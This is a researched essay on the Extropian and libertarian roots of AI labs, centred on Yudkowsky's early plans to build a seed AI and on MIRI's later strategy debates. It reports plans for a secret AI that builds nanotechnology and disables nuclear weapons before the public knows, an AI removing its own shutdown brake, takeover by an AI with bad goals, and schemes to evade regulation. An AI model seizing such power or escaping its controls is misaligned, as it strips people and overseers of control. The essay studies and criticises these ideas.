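# Transhumanist and libertarian roots of the frontier AI labs: secrecy, distrust of government, and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

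## Who were the early transhumanists, and why did many of them distrust the state?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing and limited intelligence. In *Transhumanist Values*, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) called it a loosely defined movement that had developed gradually over the previous two decades. For much of that time, its liveliest group was the Extropians, who were mostly Californian libertarians. Some people who argued on the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s later planned to create a superintelligence, a mind far more capable than any human in almost every field. Some of the group's members, funders and arguments later reached DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most capable AI models.

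The Singularity is the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence appears and present-day reasoning is no longer a guide to the future. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its best-known form in a 1993 essay. Libertarianism is the political view that the state should do as little as possible. Anarcho-capitalists are libertarians who would abolish the state and leave even law and policing to markets and contracts.

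The Extropians added hostility to the state to transhumanism, which does not require it. Several earlier writers on overcoming ageing and building better minds wanted much more government. *Cosmos-politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) describes how two British scientists of the 1920s, J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, foresaw longer lives, embryos growing outside the womb and colonies in space, and thought a world government of technical experts would manage these changes best. Bernal put his hopes in the Soviet Union. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was the first head of UNESCO and wanted it to speed the growth of a single world culture. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, was closer to the libertarians because he expected computer networks to make direct democracy universal and government unnecessary. But he also expected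 private property to become obsolete, and one libertarian reader complained in 1974 of his "outdated socialist economic views".

### The Extropians

Max More grew up in Bristol as Max O'Connor. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, describes how More came across science fiction, anarchism, free-market economics and life extension as a young man, and felt that they shared a theme of "overcoming limits and increasing freedom". He studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and became the first person in Europe to sign up with Alcor, an American firm that freezes the dead in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

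Max More moved to Los Angeles in 1988 for a doctorate at the University of Southern California, according to James Hughes's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (2002). There he and another graduate student, who wrote as T. O. (Tom) Morrow, started the magazine *Extropy*, named after their word for the opposite of entropy, or disorder. *The Extropian Creed*, by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, puts the first print run at 50 copies. An email list followed in 1991. The two men also founded the Extropy Institute, a nonprofit that organised conferences and ran the list. Hughes dates the institute to 1992, while *The Subculture*, a chapter from a book on the origins of digital money, gives 1990 and names FM-2030 as a third founder. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote at the first conference, in Sunnyvale in 1994, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans.

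The movement was tiny. In March 1995 McClellan counted about 360 paying members and another 500 people on the list, and found the institute "just scraping by" in an office upstairs in More's apartment. The group is worth studying because of who belonged to it. *A double feature on the Extropians* (2023), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, names among the prominent members Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist. It also names the programmer Hal Finney, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and the cryptographer Wei Dai, all three often suspected of being bitcoin's anonymous inventor. Anders Sandberg, who had founded a Swedish transhumanist group called Aleph, also contributed. Hanson's contributions give some idea of the tone. He proposed a market in which people would bet on whether ideas were true, and worked out what an economy would look like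 if people could copy their minds into computers.

### Order without a planner

The group's political theory came from More. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) argued that transhumanists were about to bring enormous changes on society, and so had a duty to think about what should constrain them. He proposed respect for spontaneous order as the constraint, meaning the kind of pattern that grows out of many separate choices without anyone having designed it. Markets are the standard example, and biological evolution is another.

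In version 2.6 of the movement's creed, *The Extropian Principles* (1996), More made Spontaneous Order one of five principles, beside Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism and Intelligent Technology. His first argument against the state there follows the economist Friedrich Hayek. The knowledge needed to run a society is scattered among millions of people. Prices gather that knowledge, because every purchase shifts them a little, and a planner has no comparable way of collecting it. Hence, More wrote, "no group of experts can understand and control the endless complexity" of an economy. He also claimed that central command suppresses the dissent and experiment on which progress depends.

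More had a separate argument about risk. People who want to transform themselves have to try things that may hurt them, and he held that each person should weigh those dangers alone and answer for the result. He thought that when a government makes the judgement instead, it cuts the link between choice and outcome, and people stop learning. Someone could accept that planners cannot run an economy and still want a public body to test medicines.

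Dynamic Optimism was also political. More contrasted it with the faith that "God, State, or extraterrestrials" will solve our problems, which he thought breeds passivity. Extropians who wanted a better future were supposed to build it themselves. More listed democracy with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism as something people were evolving away from, towards a network of independent agents whose plans the market would coordinate. The ten books at the head of his reading list included Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's *The Machinery of Freedom*, a standard work of anarcho-capitalism.

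This reasoning is strongest when the person who takes a risk is also the one who bears it, as with an experimental drug. For harm to bystanders, More suggested to McClellan in a discussion of pollution that the oceans and the air be made private property, so that their owners would charge for damage. That might work when someone survives to collect the payment, but it is not at all clear how it would apply to a technology that could kill everyone at once. The 1996 text has little on the subject beyond a general preference for "careful and cautious development". According to Hughes, list members occasionally discussed catastrophes but generally dismissed them as easy to remedy or as acceptable given the rewards.

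### Drugs, taxes and encryption

The theory rested on specific complaints, most importantly about drug regulation. More wrote that the Extropians "vigorously resist" those who use state coercion to impose their own judgements of whether a means of self-experimentation is safe and effective, as drug regulators do. His reading list included a guide to "smart drugs", substances taken in the hope of thinking better. *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030* (Hughes, 2012) adds that Extropians blamed regulation for the disappointing pace of science and medicine in general. Their strong feelings are understandable, since a person who hopes to live until medicine defeats ageing may die if the treatment arrives ten years late.

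McClellan also heard about a more playful scheme to avoid taxes by making a new floating country out of old oil tankers. Max More told him that society needed a system without people in the middle setting prices, allocating resources or "coming up with a national medical plan".

Encryption brought the Extropians into contact with the cypherpunks, a group of Californian programmers who wanted to limit state power by giving everybody cryptography, the mathematics of secret messages. For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, though it did not ban encryption at home. The two groups shared members from the start. According to *Cypherpunk Realism*, another chapter from the book on digital money, Finney went to the meeting that led to the cypherpunks because a "fellow Extropian", Tim May, invited him. CryptoCoinsNews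 reports that he also worked on the early development of PGP, a program for encrypting email. Romana Machado, an Extropian who worked at Apple, released a free program that hid messages in the least noticeable bits of other data.

Finney made the political case in a seven-page article in *Extropy* in early 1993. His subject was the electronic cash of the cryptographer David Chaum, whose system let people pay by computer without the bank being able to trace the payment. *Digital Cash* quotes his warning that society was on a path towards "greater government power, intrusion, and control". With cryptography, he wrote, people would control information about themselves "not because government has granted them that control" but because they alone held the keys. Szabo went to Amsterdam to work for Chaum's company. By 1995 there was enough interest for *Extropy* to publish a special issue on digital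 money, with a mock banknote on the cover that bore Hayek's portrait and the denomination "Fifteen Hayeks". One contributor, the economist Lawrence White, pointed out that electronic transfers might give ordinary consumers affordable access to offshore banking, which connected the complaint about surveillance to the complaint about taxes.

Finney's argument matters for what came later because of the method it recommends. He proposed that a few capable people write software, rather than try to persuade voters or change a law. Once the software was in use, the government's opinion of it would matter much less. He wanted secrecy to protect private individuals from the state. He was not arguing that researchers should hide their results, and he had explained in the magazine how Chaum's system worked.

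### From spontaneous order to open society

More did not hold to the 1996 creed for long. That August, in a list message headed *Re: The Extropian Principles*, he said he had been thinking of dropping Spontaneous Order for well over a year. His reasons had more to do with clarity than with politics. Newcomers did not understand the phrase, and it might suggest that Extropians liked every spontaneous order and its results. Sandberg told More that September that the idea had interesting uses in AI and medicine, but that many Extropians seemed to be most interested in applying it to society, or at least posted most about that. The replacement More had in mind at this stage, Self-Ownership, was no less libertarian, and his outline of it included free markets under the heading of voluntary relationships.

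More made the real change two years later. In an October 1998 message about the draft of version 3.0, he wrote that markets were still usually the best way of organizing things, but that he no longer wanted to make them essential to the creed. He said it would be compatible even with an economy without money, if somebody could make one work, but not with "a Stalinist transhumanism." Ten days later he announced the revised text, which replaced the old principle with one called Open Society.

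In *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0*, More (1998) was less opposed to the state than he had been. He now favoured the rule of law, and described law and government as means to happiness and progress, to be judged by whether they keep a society open. His scepticism of "political solutions" in 1996 had become scepticism of "coercive political solutions", and his earlier rejection of central control by self-proclaimed experts had become a rejection of "coercive central control". The added word "coercive" leaves room for a state, which the earlier wording did not.

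Few of his readers appear to have moved with him. Hughes reports a poll of the Extropian list from February and March 2002 in which 56% of respondents called themselves libertarian or chose "anarchist/self-governance". More than 80% of respondents were male, and more than half were under 30. On average, they expected the next breakthrough that would radically reshape humanity's future to come in 2017. The respondents were self-selected, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that libertarian and anarchist views were still common on the list four years after the revision.

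### The other transhumanists

Transhumanists outside California had a different mix of politics. Sandberg pointed out in 1994 that transhumanism was compatible with almost any politics, and that the libertarian version dominated online because its followers were better organised. Bostrom and the British utilitarian philosopher David Pearce set up an alternative, the World Transhumanist Association. It is usually dated to 1998, though Hughes gives 1997. Its members wanted academic respectability and a wider range of opinion than was tolerated on the Extropian list.

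Bostrom, Sandberg, Pearce, More and several dozen others drafted the association's declaration. Like the Extropians, they opposed bans on new technology. Unlike More in 1996, they warned that a war or accident with advanced technology might wipe out intelligent life, and called for a social order in which people could carry out responsible decisions. In the accompanying questions and answers, they allowed that a society could tax the rich and provide enhancements free if it disliked the inequality they might cause. Hughes emphasizes the contrast, probably rightly, since the declaration treats a technological catastrophe as a matter for public policy. He was hardly neutral, however, as he had been a member of the Democratic Socialists of America since 1980 and later ran the association.

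Hughes called his own programme democratic transhumanism. Its supporters wanted the same technologies as the Extropians, but with public research money, safety rules and access for everyone through universal health care. Utne's *The Next Digital Divide* gives drug trials, which More's circle resented, as an example of the safeguards they accepted. Libertarians on the Extropian list were unconvinced. In January 2002, one of them argued in a reply headed *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism* that anyone who was a transhumanist but not a libertarian must believe society may forbid people to enhance themselves even when they harm nobody else. Hughes could accept a right to harmless enhancement and still ask who decides which enhancements are harmless, a harder question that this argument does not address.

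The best evidence on how members divided politically comes from two surveys of the association. Hughes (2006) published the results in *Politics of the WTA* to rebut a charge that the association was socialist. The table adds up the detailed answers under each of his headings.

| Political view of members | 2003 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian (including European liberals and anarcho-capitalists) | 23% | 22% |
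| Progressive (including greens, social democrats and US-style liberals) | 21% | 21% |
| Socialist (including left anarchists and communists) | 14% | 17% |
| Moderate | 7% | 8% |
| Conservative | 4% | 2% |
| Advocate of a future political system | 8% | 10% |
| Other | 9% | 7% |
| Not political | 15% | 12% |

Libertarians of all kinds made up less than a quarter of the association, compared with more than half of those who answered the Extropian poll. The questions differed, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain. The left did not have a majority either. Hughes wrote in 2012 that left-wing members had outnumbered libertarians and conservatives by two to one in his surveys of 2003, 2005 and 2007. His own table does not support this for the first two surveys, where the left led by 35% to 27% in 2003 and 38% to 24% in 2005. The 2005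 ratio reaches two to one only if European liberals are not counted as libertarians.

Even the Extropians were less detached from politics by then. In 2001 the artist Natasha Vita-More, who was married to More, announced a political action committee to defend biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI against their opponents. Hughes expected lobbying for science to weaken the group's anarchism by showing members how much of it the state funds.

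The quarrel within the association peaked in 2009. According to Hughes, libertarians and "Singularitarians", people who put their hopes in the Singularity, campaigned to take over the board and pushed out the left, and money from the investor Peter Thiel then helped them dominate the movement. Hughes was on the losing side, and the winners would probably describe it differently. The Singularitarians had long had groups of their own. Around 2000 Yudkowsky started a mailing list for people who wanted to discuss superintelligence without first having to defend the subject. He called it SL4, short for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how startling an idea about the future can be. In 2000 he and two backers also founded a nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, to build a superintelligence.

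## How did they plan to build superintelligence, and who was to do it?

Yudkowsky published his plan half a year before he had an institute to carry it out. In *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a message to the Extropians' list on New Year's Day, he announced a very long web document on how to reach the Singularity, with a target date of 2010. He was 20, and his signature line included "Voting for Libertarians".

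In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) aimed to change the future rather than predict it. He wanted to create at least one mind beyond the human level, with enough power to prevent a catastrophe and take the next step. He planned to do this with a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person, redesigns itself to become more intelligent, and then uses the added intelligence to redesign itself again.

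### Racing nanotechnology

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because of nanotechnology, by which he meant molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including more of themselves. He expected several powerful organisations to develop the military uses as fast as they could and then try blackmail or outright attack. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make a war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He thought most people on Earth would probably become casualties, and saw a significant chance that nobody would survive.

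He then estimated when each technology would arrive if work continued at its current pace and nothing else intervened. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2012, or perhaps by 2010 or earlier given recent news. He expected AI in 2020 and the copying of human minds into computers in 2040. By these estimates, the weapons would come about ten years before AI. But he thought money and effort could speed up AI fairly easily, whereas the copying of minds was too far behind to catch up. He therefore treated 2010 as the deadline for building AI, though he would have preferred 2005.

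Yudkowsky admitted that the figures were his own best guesses and that he found the descent into war hard to picture in detail. But he relied on them to conclude that people could not be choosy about "what kind of Singularity we get", because he expected the world to end without one. No such weapons had appeared by the end of 2010.

### An industry first

In January 2000 Yudkowsky thought that building a mind was too complex for any single private team with a realistic budget. He expected a group that tried it alone to use up its resources on a few simple algorithms. He wanted to spread the work by making the project open source, which means publishing a program's code so that anyone can use and improve it, as the developers of the Linux operating system had done.

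Yudkowsky planned to begin with Flare, a new programming language. Flare was not strictly necessary, but it was much easier to explain than AI, and it would bring in programmers and give the organisation an early success. Next came Aicore, a general framework for reasoning. Other programmers would write modules for it on particular subjects, such as a company's cash flow. He deliberately chose a dull first commercial use for it, which was helping people write and debug software. By his account, information technology took up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a substantial saving there would give companies a reason to adopt the system and improve it. An AI that understood programs would also be closer to being able to rewrite its own code.

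Yudkowsky hoped to start an AI gold rush within four years and finish in another six. By then the industry's tools and experts would support a research project to build the seed AI, which he called Elisson. His main precedent was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that made discoveries in fields from game-playing to chip design. Yudkowsky apologised for describing Flare and Aicore, which did not exist yet, and called doing so "aggravated vaporware".

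Even in the open-source version of the plan, the last step would be quick and secret. Once Elisson looked promising, the institute would rent the best supercomputer it could for a few days, at a cost of a couple of million dollars. Yudkowsky expected the program to pass rapidly from well below human intelligence to well above it, since each gain in its programming skill would help it make the next one. With a small laboratory in the institute's basement, the program might then develop nanotechnology in a couple of days. Its machines would multiply unnoticed until there were enough to disable the world's nuclear weapons and stop riots. The public would find out only then.

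### Rich friends and foreign copies

The Singularity Institute would pay for the prototype and the final project. Yudkowsky ruled out venture capital because investors would insist on owning the code, and because he was not seeking a profit. He thought $100,000 would be enough to start, provided that $300,000 was available to cover three years. He wanted between $100 million and $1 billion to have a good chance of finishing before nanotechnology arrived. Foundations might help at first, but he expected most of the money to come from Silicon Valley, and he hoped to make the institute the favourite charity of "every technomillionaire".

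He also listed the conditions for the easiest and safest path. They included "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley", open-source programmers who believed in seed AI, and supercomputer owners who would either believe in the project or choose to ignore it. They also included "no interference from politicians" and no television craze about the Singularity. He did not expect to get all this, since it required that nobody outside a small technophile minority hear of the idea and believe it.

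Yudkowsky therefore argued that Singularitarians should oppose attempts to regulate AI, and evade the rules if those attempts succeeded. He thought a complete ban unlikely in the United States, and considered a ban on public funding or a duty to disclose research more plausible. Some laws might still be inconvenient enough to drive the project to Australia or, "if necessary, China". The group should therefore keep copies of its work in several foreign countries, so that nobody could stop it from taking the work along. If there were a total ban, the project could go underground, with contributors hiding their identities and sending in their code by encrypted email, much as the cypherpunks would have advised. Yudkowsky hoped that an obvious readiness to leave might make legislators reconsider, though he did not expect much from this. He meant these plans as contingencies and did not suggest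 that anyone move yet.

He worried about the institute's own board of directors as well as politicians. In what he called his nightmare scenario, the seed AI was ready to run and the board lost its nerve, or began to demand unworkable safety rules. He asked who should decide how to program the final AI, and first answered "Well, me, of course", then settled on whoever understood the AI best. He thought the deepest questions about the Singularity were engineering questions, and that a vote would only make them political, whether the voters were a few Singularitarians or the whole planet.

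Yudkowsky did not want all the power in his own hands either, and he proposed openness as a safeguard. The institute would publish its accounts and salaries, and if the board interfered, the engineers could take the code and start again elsewhere. This would have protected the engineers from the board, but it would have done nothing to protect everyone else if the engineers made a mistake.

### From open source to a private team

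The institute began in July 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins as Yudkowsky's two backers. By April 2001, he had noted at the top of his plan that much of it was obsolete. He now thought an AI industry might be unnecessary, and the institute did not currently intend to use open-source development. He had also reduced the long sequence of technologies to three stages of a seed AI, designed by "a private research team".

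He explained that he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources. If it proved harder than he hoped, he could fall back on the open-source plan. He did not mention any danger in publishing the code; the safety case for confidentiality has a separate history. He also did not discuss in the note how the change would affect the engineers. Their freedom to leave had depended largely on the code being public, and private code would make it much harder for them to leave and continue the work elsewhere.

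### From fast to friendly

The project's purpose changed more slowly than its organisation. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) distinguishes three plans that Yudkowsky held in turn. At first he wanted to accelerate AI as much as possible, assuming that a sufficiently intelligent machine would have good values anyway. Then he wanted to work out how to make a Friendly AI, a superintelligence whose goals are reliably good for people, and build one that could look after the world. Later he favoured a more limited AI that would carry out a single decisive task.

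The change from the first plan to the second is usually dated to about 2003, by which time Yudkowsky had concluded that intelligence does not bring morality with it. He had partly reached this view two years earlier. Yudkowsky (2001) warned in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that an unfriendly AI smarter than humans, loose on the internet, would be a total loss for humanity, and that programmers would have to get its goals right before it became that intelligent.

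Yudkowsky also designed a simple brake. A program that normally made 1,000 improvements to itself in a day would stop at 50,000 unchecked improvements and call its programmers. If it reached 51,000, it would shut down. He called this a makeshift, since an AI clever enough to understand its own code could remove the brake unless it agreed with the reasons for having one.

Yudkowsky still wanted secrecy, even with the new concern about safety. If a project's AI suddenly began to advance rapidly, he wanted the project to call the institute's specialist in friendliness. He did not want the specialist to tell anyone else, "including me", unless the public had become used to the idea of a Singularity.

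### One operating system for the Solar System

*Creating Friendly AI* also contains Yudkowsky's fullest account of what would happen after people succeeded in building a Friendly AI. He expected the first one above the human level to turn itself into a "Sysop", short for the system operator who runs a computer network. It would act as a single operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. Everyone alive could either move into a computer and own a six-billionth of the Solar System or stay on Earth. Owners could do as they liked with their share unless they tried to harm someone. For example, an owner who tried to turn some of it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error.

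It was strange for a libertarian to look forward to the Sysop. Yudkowsky had written in *The Plan to Singularity* that power is "something that other people use to screw up your life". The Sysop would have more power than any government in history, and people could neither vote it out nor escape to another country.

Yudkowsky argued that a Sysop underneath all communities would prevent two dangers that arise when many independent communities each have their own AI and their own rules. An Extropian might be expected to prefer that arrangement, and he took his example of it from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. If weapons are stronger than defences, a single aggressive AI is enough to destroy every community that is not already invulnerable. Yudkowsky compared founding new communities to turning over cards from a pack, where the ace of spades eventually comes up. If defences are stronger, the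 rulers of an evil community could create and torture trillions of victims, and nobody outside could stop them.

The result looks rather like the minimal state that some libertarians accept, which prevents violence, keeps track of property and otherwise leaves people alone. Yudkowsky answered the fear of concentrated power by arguing that humans abuse power because evolution rewarded their ancestors for doing so, and that a designed mind need not share this tendency. The programmers also would not impose a Sysop on anyone. They would build an AI with good values, and if it concluded that nobody should hold so much power, it would choose many separate civilisations instead.

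These answers make sense only if the AI really is Friendly, and a small team would have to judge that in advance. Libertarians object to a planner partly because the planner may be wrong and nobody will be able to leave. That objection applies fully to the team, even if it does not apply to a perfect machine. The Sysop would not have protected existing property either. Yudkowsky remarked that it would not care how many "green pieces of paper" anyone owned.

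### Could a small team overtake everyone else?

Once Yudkowsky had given up on an industry, his plan depended on a small group being able to get so far ahead that the rest of the world could not catch up. Robin Hanson, the economist from the Extropian list, thought this very unlikely. The two argued about it in blog posts from late 2008, which the institute later collected as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability.

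Hanson asked readers to imagine they were investors hearing a pitch from a company called UberTool. The company planned to develop tools that helped it make better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it could dominate most industries. Hanson pointed out that tools improve one another all the time, but by his count no more than three bursts of such improvement in human history had been strong enough to change the world economy's growth rate substantially.

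Hanson also gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team developed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, and showed them to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. The team had the right idea and a long head start, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, as well as a few key ones, to be effective, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools.

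Hanson listed conditions that determine how far a winner gets ahead of its competitors. The lead grows if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if one success makes the next easier. It shrinks if information leaks, or if firms share technical standards or need parts from each other. Hanson thought the gains from farming and industry had been spread more evenly than those from earlier transitions mainly because information leaked more easily, and he expected leaks to help spread future gains too.

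Yudkowsky accepted the list but thought it left out the most important condition, how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself further. Engelbart's tools did little to improve the brains that designed them, whereas a seed AI would improve the system doing the designing. Yudkowsky thought the right precedent was the human brain, which had allowed one species to take over the world.

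He distinguished three kinds of technology. With some, nobody gets far ahead even if everyone keeps secrets. With others, one party wins everything only if the competitors refuse to share, and he thought nanotechnology was probably like this. He believed AI had "upward cliffs", meaning that however much the competitors had shared, the next discovery could let one of them take over the world. An AI with bad goals would then do so, because it would gain far more by seizing everything than by trading.

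Hanson warned that any new technology can look like a fight to the finish, and that if people expect one, they will stop sharing and start racing, which brings it about. He said that anyone who claimed AI was different from all earlier technologies needed a very good argument, which he had not yet heard. Yudkowsky answered that the cliffs were a feature of the technology and did not depend on anybody's attitude. He added that having the option to rule the world did not mean using it to hurt people.

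Hanson's point about small insights is hard to dismiss, partly because Yudkowsky had once made much the same point. In January 2000 he wanted thousands of outside programmers because he thought a mind was too complex for one project. He changed his view because of progress in his own theory, but that theory had not produced a working seed AI.

Hanson's evidence has a weakness too, since it comes entirely from a world in which humans did all the inventing. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* makes this objection, arguing that a trend in past growth rates is a poor guide to a new event unless one knows what causes the trend. A later comparison of the two men's forecasts, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, favors Yudkowsky in their disagreement about Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge that Hanson admired. Modern language models do not need it, and Hanson had partly conceded by 2011. But the disagreement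 about Cyc concerned how to build AI, so its outcome is little evidence about whether one team could get far ahead of all the others. Hanson has not changed his mind on that question, and Hanania reports in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* that he still thinks it highly unlikely that a fast takeoff will end the world.

### One decisive task

The institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, continued for more than a decade to describe building a Friendly AI as its own job. In a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky reasoned that somebody has to build one, and that "'Someone' is us".

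Yudkowsky's third plan required less of the AI. Sometime between 2014 and 2016, according to participants in the discussion of Wei Dai's post, MIRI's researchers began to think about an AI that would carry out a limited task under human direction, instead of one that would run the world according to humanity's deeper wishes. The task, which they called a "pivotal act", had to be big enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous superintelligence. One example was to copy researchers' minds into computers, where they could think much faster and solve the harder problem of Friendliness. Another was to melt all the GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run.

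The technical problem was somewhat easier for a limited AI, because it would not need a complete theory of what is good for humanity. But the political problem was, if anything, worse. A Sysop with good values would restrain its makers as well as everyone else, while an AI that takes orders leaves its operators in charge of something that can overpower the rest of the world.

### Was it a bad plan?

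Wei Dai, the cryptographer from the Extropian list, had argued with Yudkowsky about strategy since 2004. In 2025 he revisited MIRI's plan from about 2013, when MIRI still hoped for an AI that would look after the world. MIRI gave up the plan mainly because making an AI safe turned out to be so difficult. Wei Dai claims people could have known the plan was bad even if the technical work had been easy.

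Wei Dai's first objection is that, to meet a deadline, the team would have built a superintelligence using its own new and disputed answers to ethical questions, such as what makes a moral claim true. He thinks nobody should do this while most professional philosophers disagree with the answers.

He also thinks a small team would have missed dangers that are hard to notice or explain. In his own field, cryptography, researchers publish proofs that their systems are secure, and a whole research community has strong reasons to look for mistakes. Even so, some widely used systems have failed years later because a proof rested on a false assumption. He argues that a small group working fast and in secret on a much harder problem could never be confident enough to start its AI. A careful group would therefore never start it, which would make the project pointless, and starting it anyway would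 be reckless.

The other two objections would hold even if the machine worked. A few people would at some point have had the power to change or destroy the world, and most people, had they known, would not have trusted them with it. Wei Dai compares this with a recent public statement that nobody should build superintelligence without strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it is safe. He also charges that the plan drew DeepMind and OpenAI into the race, a claim about influence that needs a different kind of evidence. He preferred to delay AI and use cloning or embryo selection to raise more people of exceptional intelligence, who could then work on the problem.

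Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied because he felt someone should argue the other side. He described his answer as three-quarters honest opinion and one-quarter devil's advocacy. He did not deny the faults of MIRI's plan, but thought that anyone who built a superintelligence would share them, including an international project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. He argued that such a project would follow a fairer procedure but would still use untested ethics, overlook hidden dangers and leave a few people in a position to seize power. If it waited for the world to agree, somebody else would build a superintelligence first. More geniuses would not help either, because they would speed up dangerous AI as well as safe AI. Byrnes understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad but every alternative was worse.

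This repeats the argument of 2000, with a careless AI project in place of military nanotechnology. As Byrnes said, it depends on whether the world could simply refrain from building superintelligence, and he took Yudkowsky to believe that it could delay for a decade or two at most. He was right to demand a comparison of alternatives. But the comparison favours a careful team only if its AI is more likely to be safe than a rival's, and Wei Dai argued that hidden dangers would have kept the team from knowing this.

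MIRI's later conduct is one piece of evidence in the team's favour. In about 2011 Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the institute, argued that a main purpose of a small team was to have people who would abandon a design if they could not show it to be safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where this dispute took place, thinks events proved Shulman right. MIRI did several years of confidential research, decided it would not work, and stopped, and it now campaigns for an international ban.

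Habryka also doubted that MIRI had ever meant to build the AI and take over the world with it. He had spent several hours a week with its researchers for about a decade, and he saw them trying to make technical progress, create a public field of research, and help important decision-makers think clearly. They published ideas for how a powerful AI might be used, but he saw a "huge enormous gulf" between planning to take over the world and advising whoever was going to build such an AI anyway. Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, remembered more ambitious conversations. When she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, her colleagues told her that this was much too small. She acknowledged that it was unclear how much influence MIRI expected to have.

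Much of the disagreement comes from talking about different years. There is little doubt about the period up to about 2013, because Yudkowsky said repeatedly and in public that the institute would build the AI. Even then, a passage that Taylor found allowed for "a functional equivalent" of MIRI to do it. Recollections of later years conflict, and outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because MIRI kept some of its research confidential. Wei Dai originally described a plan for a Friendly AI "to take over the world", but changed this to a "world-altering" one after the exchange with Habryka and Taylor. He guesses that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the keenest to help build such an AI and the most influential.

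## Why did they expect regulation to fail?

In the plan he published on New Year's Day 2000, Yudkowsky advised Singularitarians to evade laws against AI. He explained why he opposed such laws in a companion piece published the same day, *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), which reserved the name "Singularitarian" for people who actively work to bring about the Singularity. Under its last principle, Nonsuppression, Singularitarians should not try to stop other people from developing a technology.

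Yudkowsky knew that this rule was in tension with his wish for AI to arrive before nanotechnology. Delaying nanotechnology would have made that easier, but he had spoken out against banning or regulating it.

Part of his explanation was cultural. The Singularitarian idea, he wrote, "grew out of transhumanist anarchocapitalism, which grew out of libertarian science fiction", and people with that background despised anyone who wanted to hold technology back. He claimed that if the people holding technology back had their way, penicillin would still be in drug trials. But he conceded that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument", and he also offered four arguments.

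### Four arguments for leaving technology alone

One reason came from the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in which each side gains by attacking the other, but if both attack, both end up worse off than if neither had. Yudkowsky pointed out that for every person who loves AI and fears nanotechnology, there is probably another who loves nanotechnology and fears AI. If each campaigns against the other's work, both lose, and the decisions pass to organisations with less foresight.

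This is a sensible case for a truce among enthusiasts, but it leaves open whether the public should regulate either group. The public would bear the risks of both technologies and is not a party to the truce.

Yudkowsky also argued that bans move dangerous work to worse places. If the Western democracies slowed nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it instead. He compared this to refusing to build nuclear weapons in the Second World War, which could have given victory to Hitler or, later, Stalin. He made an exception for weapons that already exist, and was "fully in favor" of stopping dangerous technologies from spreading. He objected only to stopping their development, which he thought suicidal.

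The exception is a large one for an anarcho-capitalist, because governments negotiate and enforce controls on nuclear weapons. The main claim depends on whether the people who ignore a ban can do the work. Terrorists are unlikely to be able to build today's most capable AI models, which require huge numbers of advanced chips. A rival great power is much more likely to be able to, so the argument still has force against one country restricting itself alone. But a great power can also sign an agreement, so the argument supports joint restrictions at least as well as it supports no restrictions.

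He also worried that fear would spread from one technology to the next, and compared a campaign against nanotechnology to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. He thought anyone who persuaded Congress to pass a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would end up with a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that covered AI and brain implants as well. Lawmakers have mostly regulated such technologies separately. The European Union, for example, adopted rules on releasing genetically modified organisms in 1990 and its AI Act in 2024.

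Yudkowsky also argued that humans, with the minds evolution gave them, cannot trust themselves to know which technologies to suppress. Nanotechnology research, for example, might turn out to be necessary for the hardware that AI needs. He compared suppression to "trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires".

This humility seems to apply as much to speeding technology up as to slowing it down. Someone who does not know enough to suppress nanotechnology may not know enough to accelerate AI either, which Yudkowsky was trying to do. He would presumably reply that suppression, unlike acceleration, is coercive. He described the principle as a ban on *starting* suppression, much as libertarians object to starting violence but not to self-defence, and he thought it acceptable to suppress any project that attacked others. But a project that might kill everyone imposes a risk on other people even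 if it never attacks them.

Elsewhere in the same document, he added that delay means more deaths. About 150,000 people die every day, and he wanted his four living grandparents to see the Singularity. He thought somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, so he saw no point in leaving the choice to a later generation.

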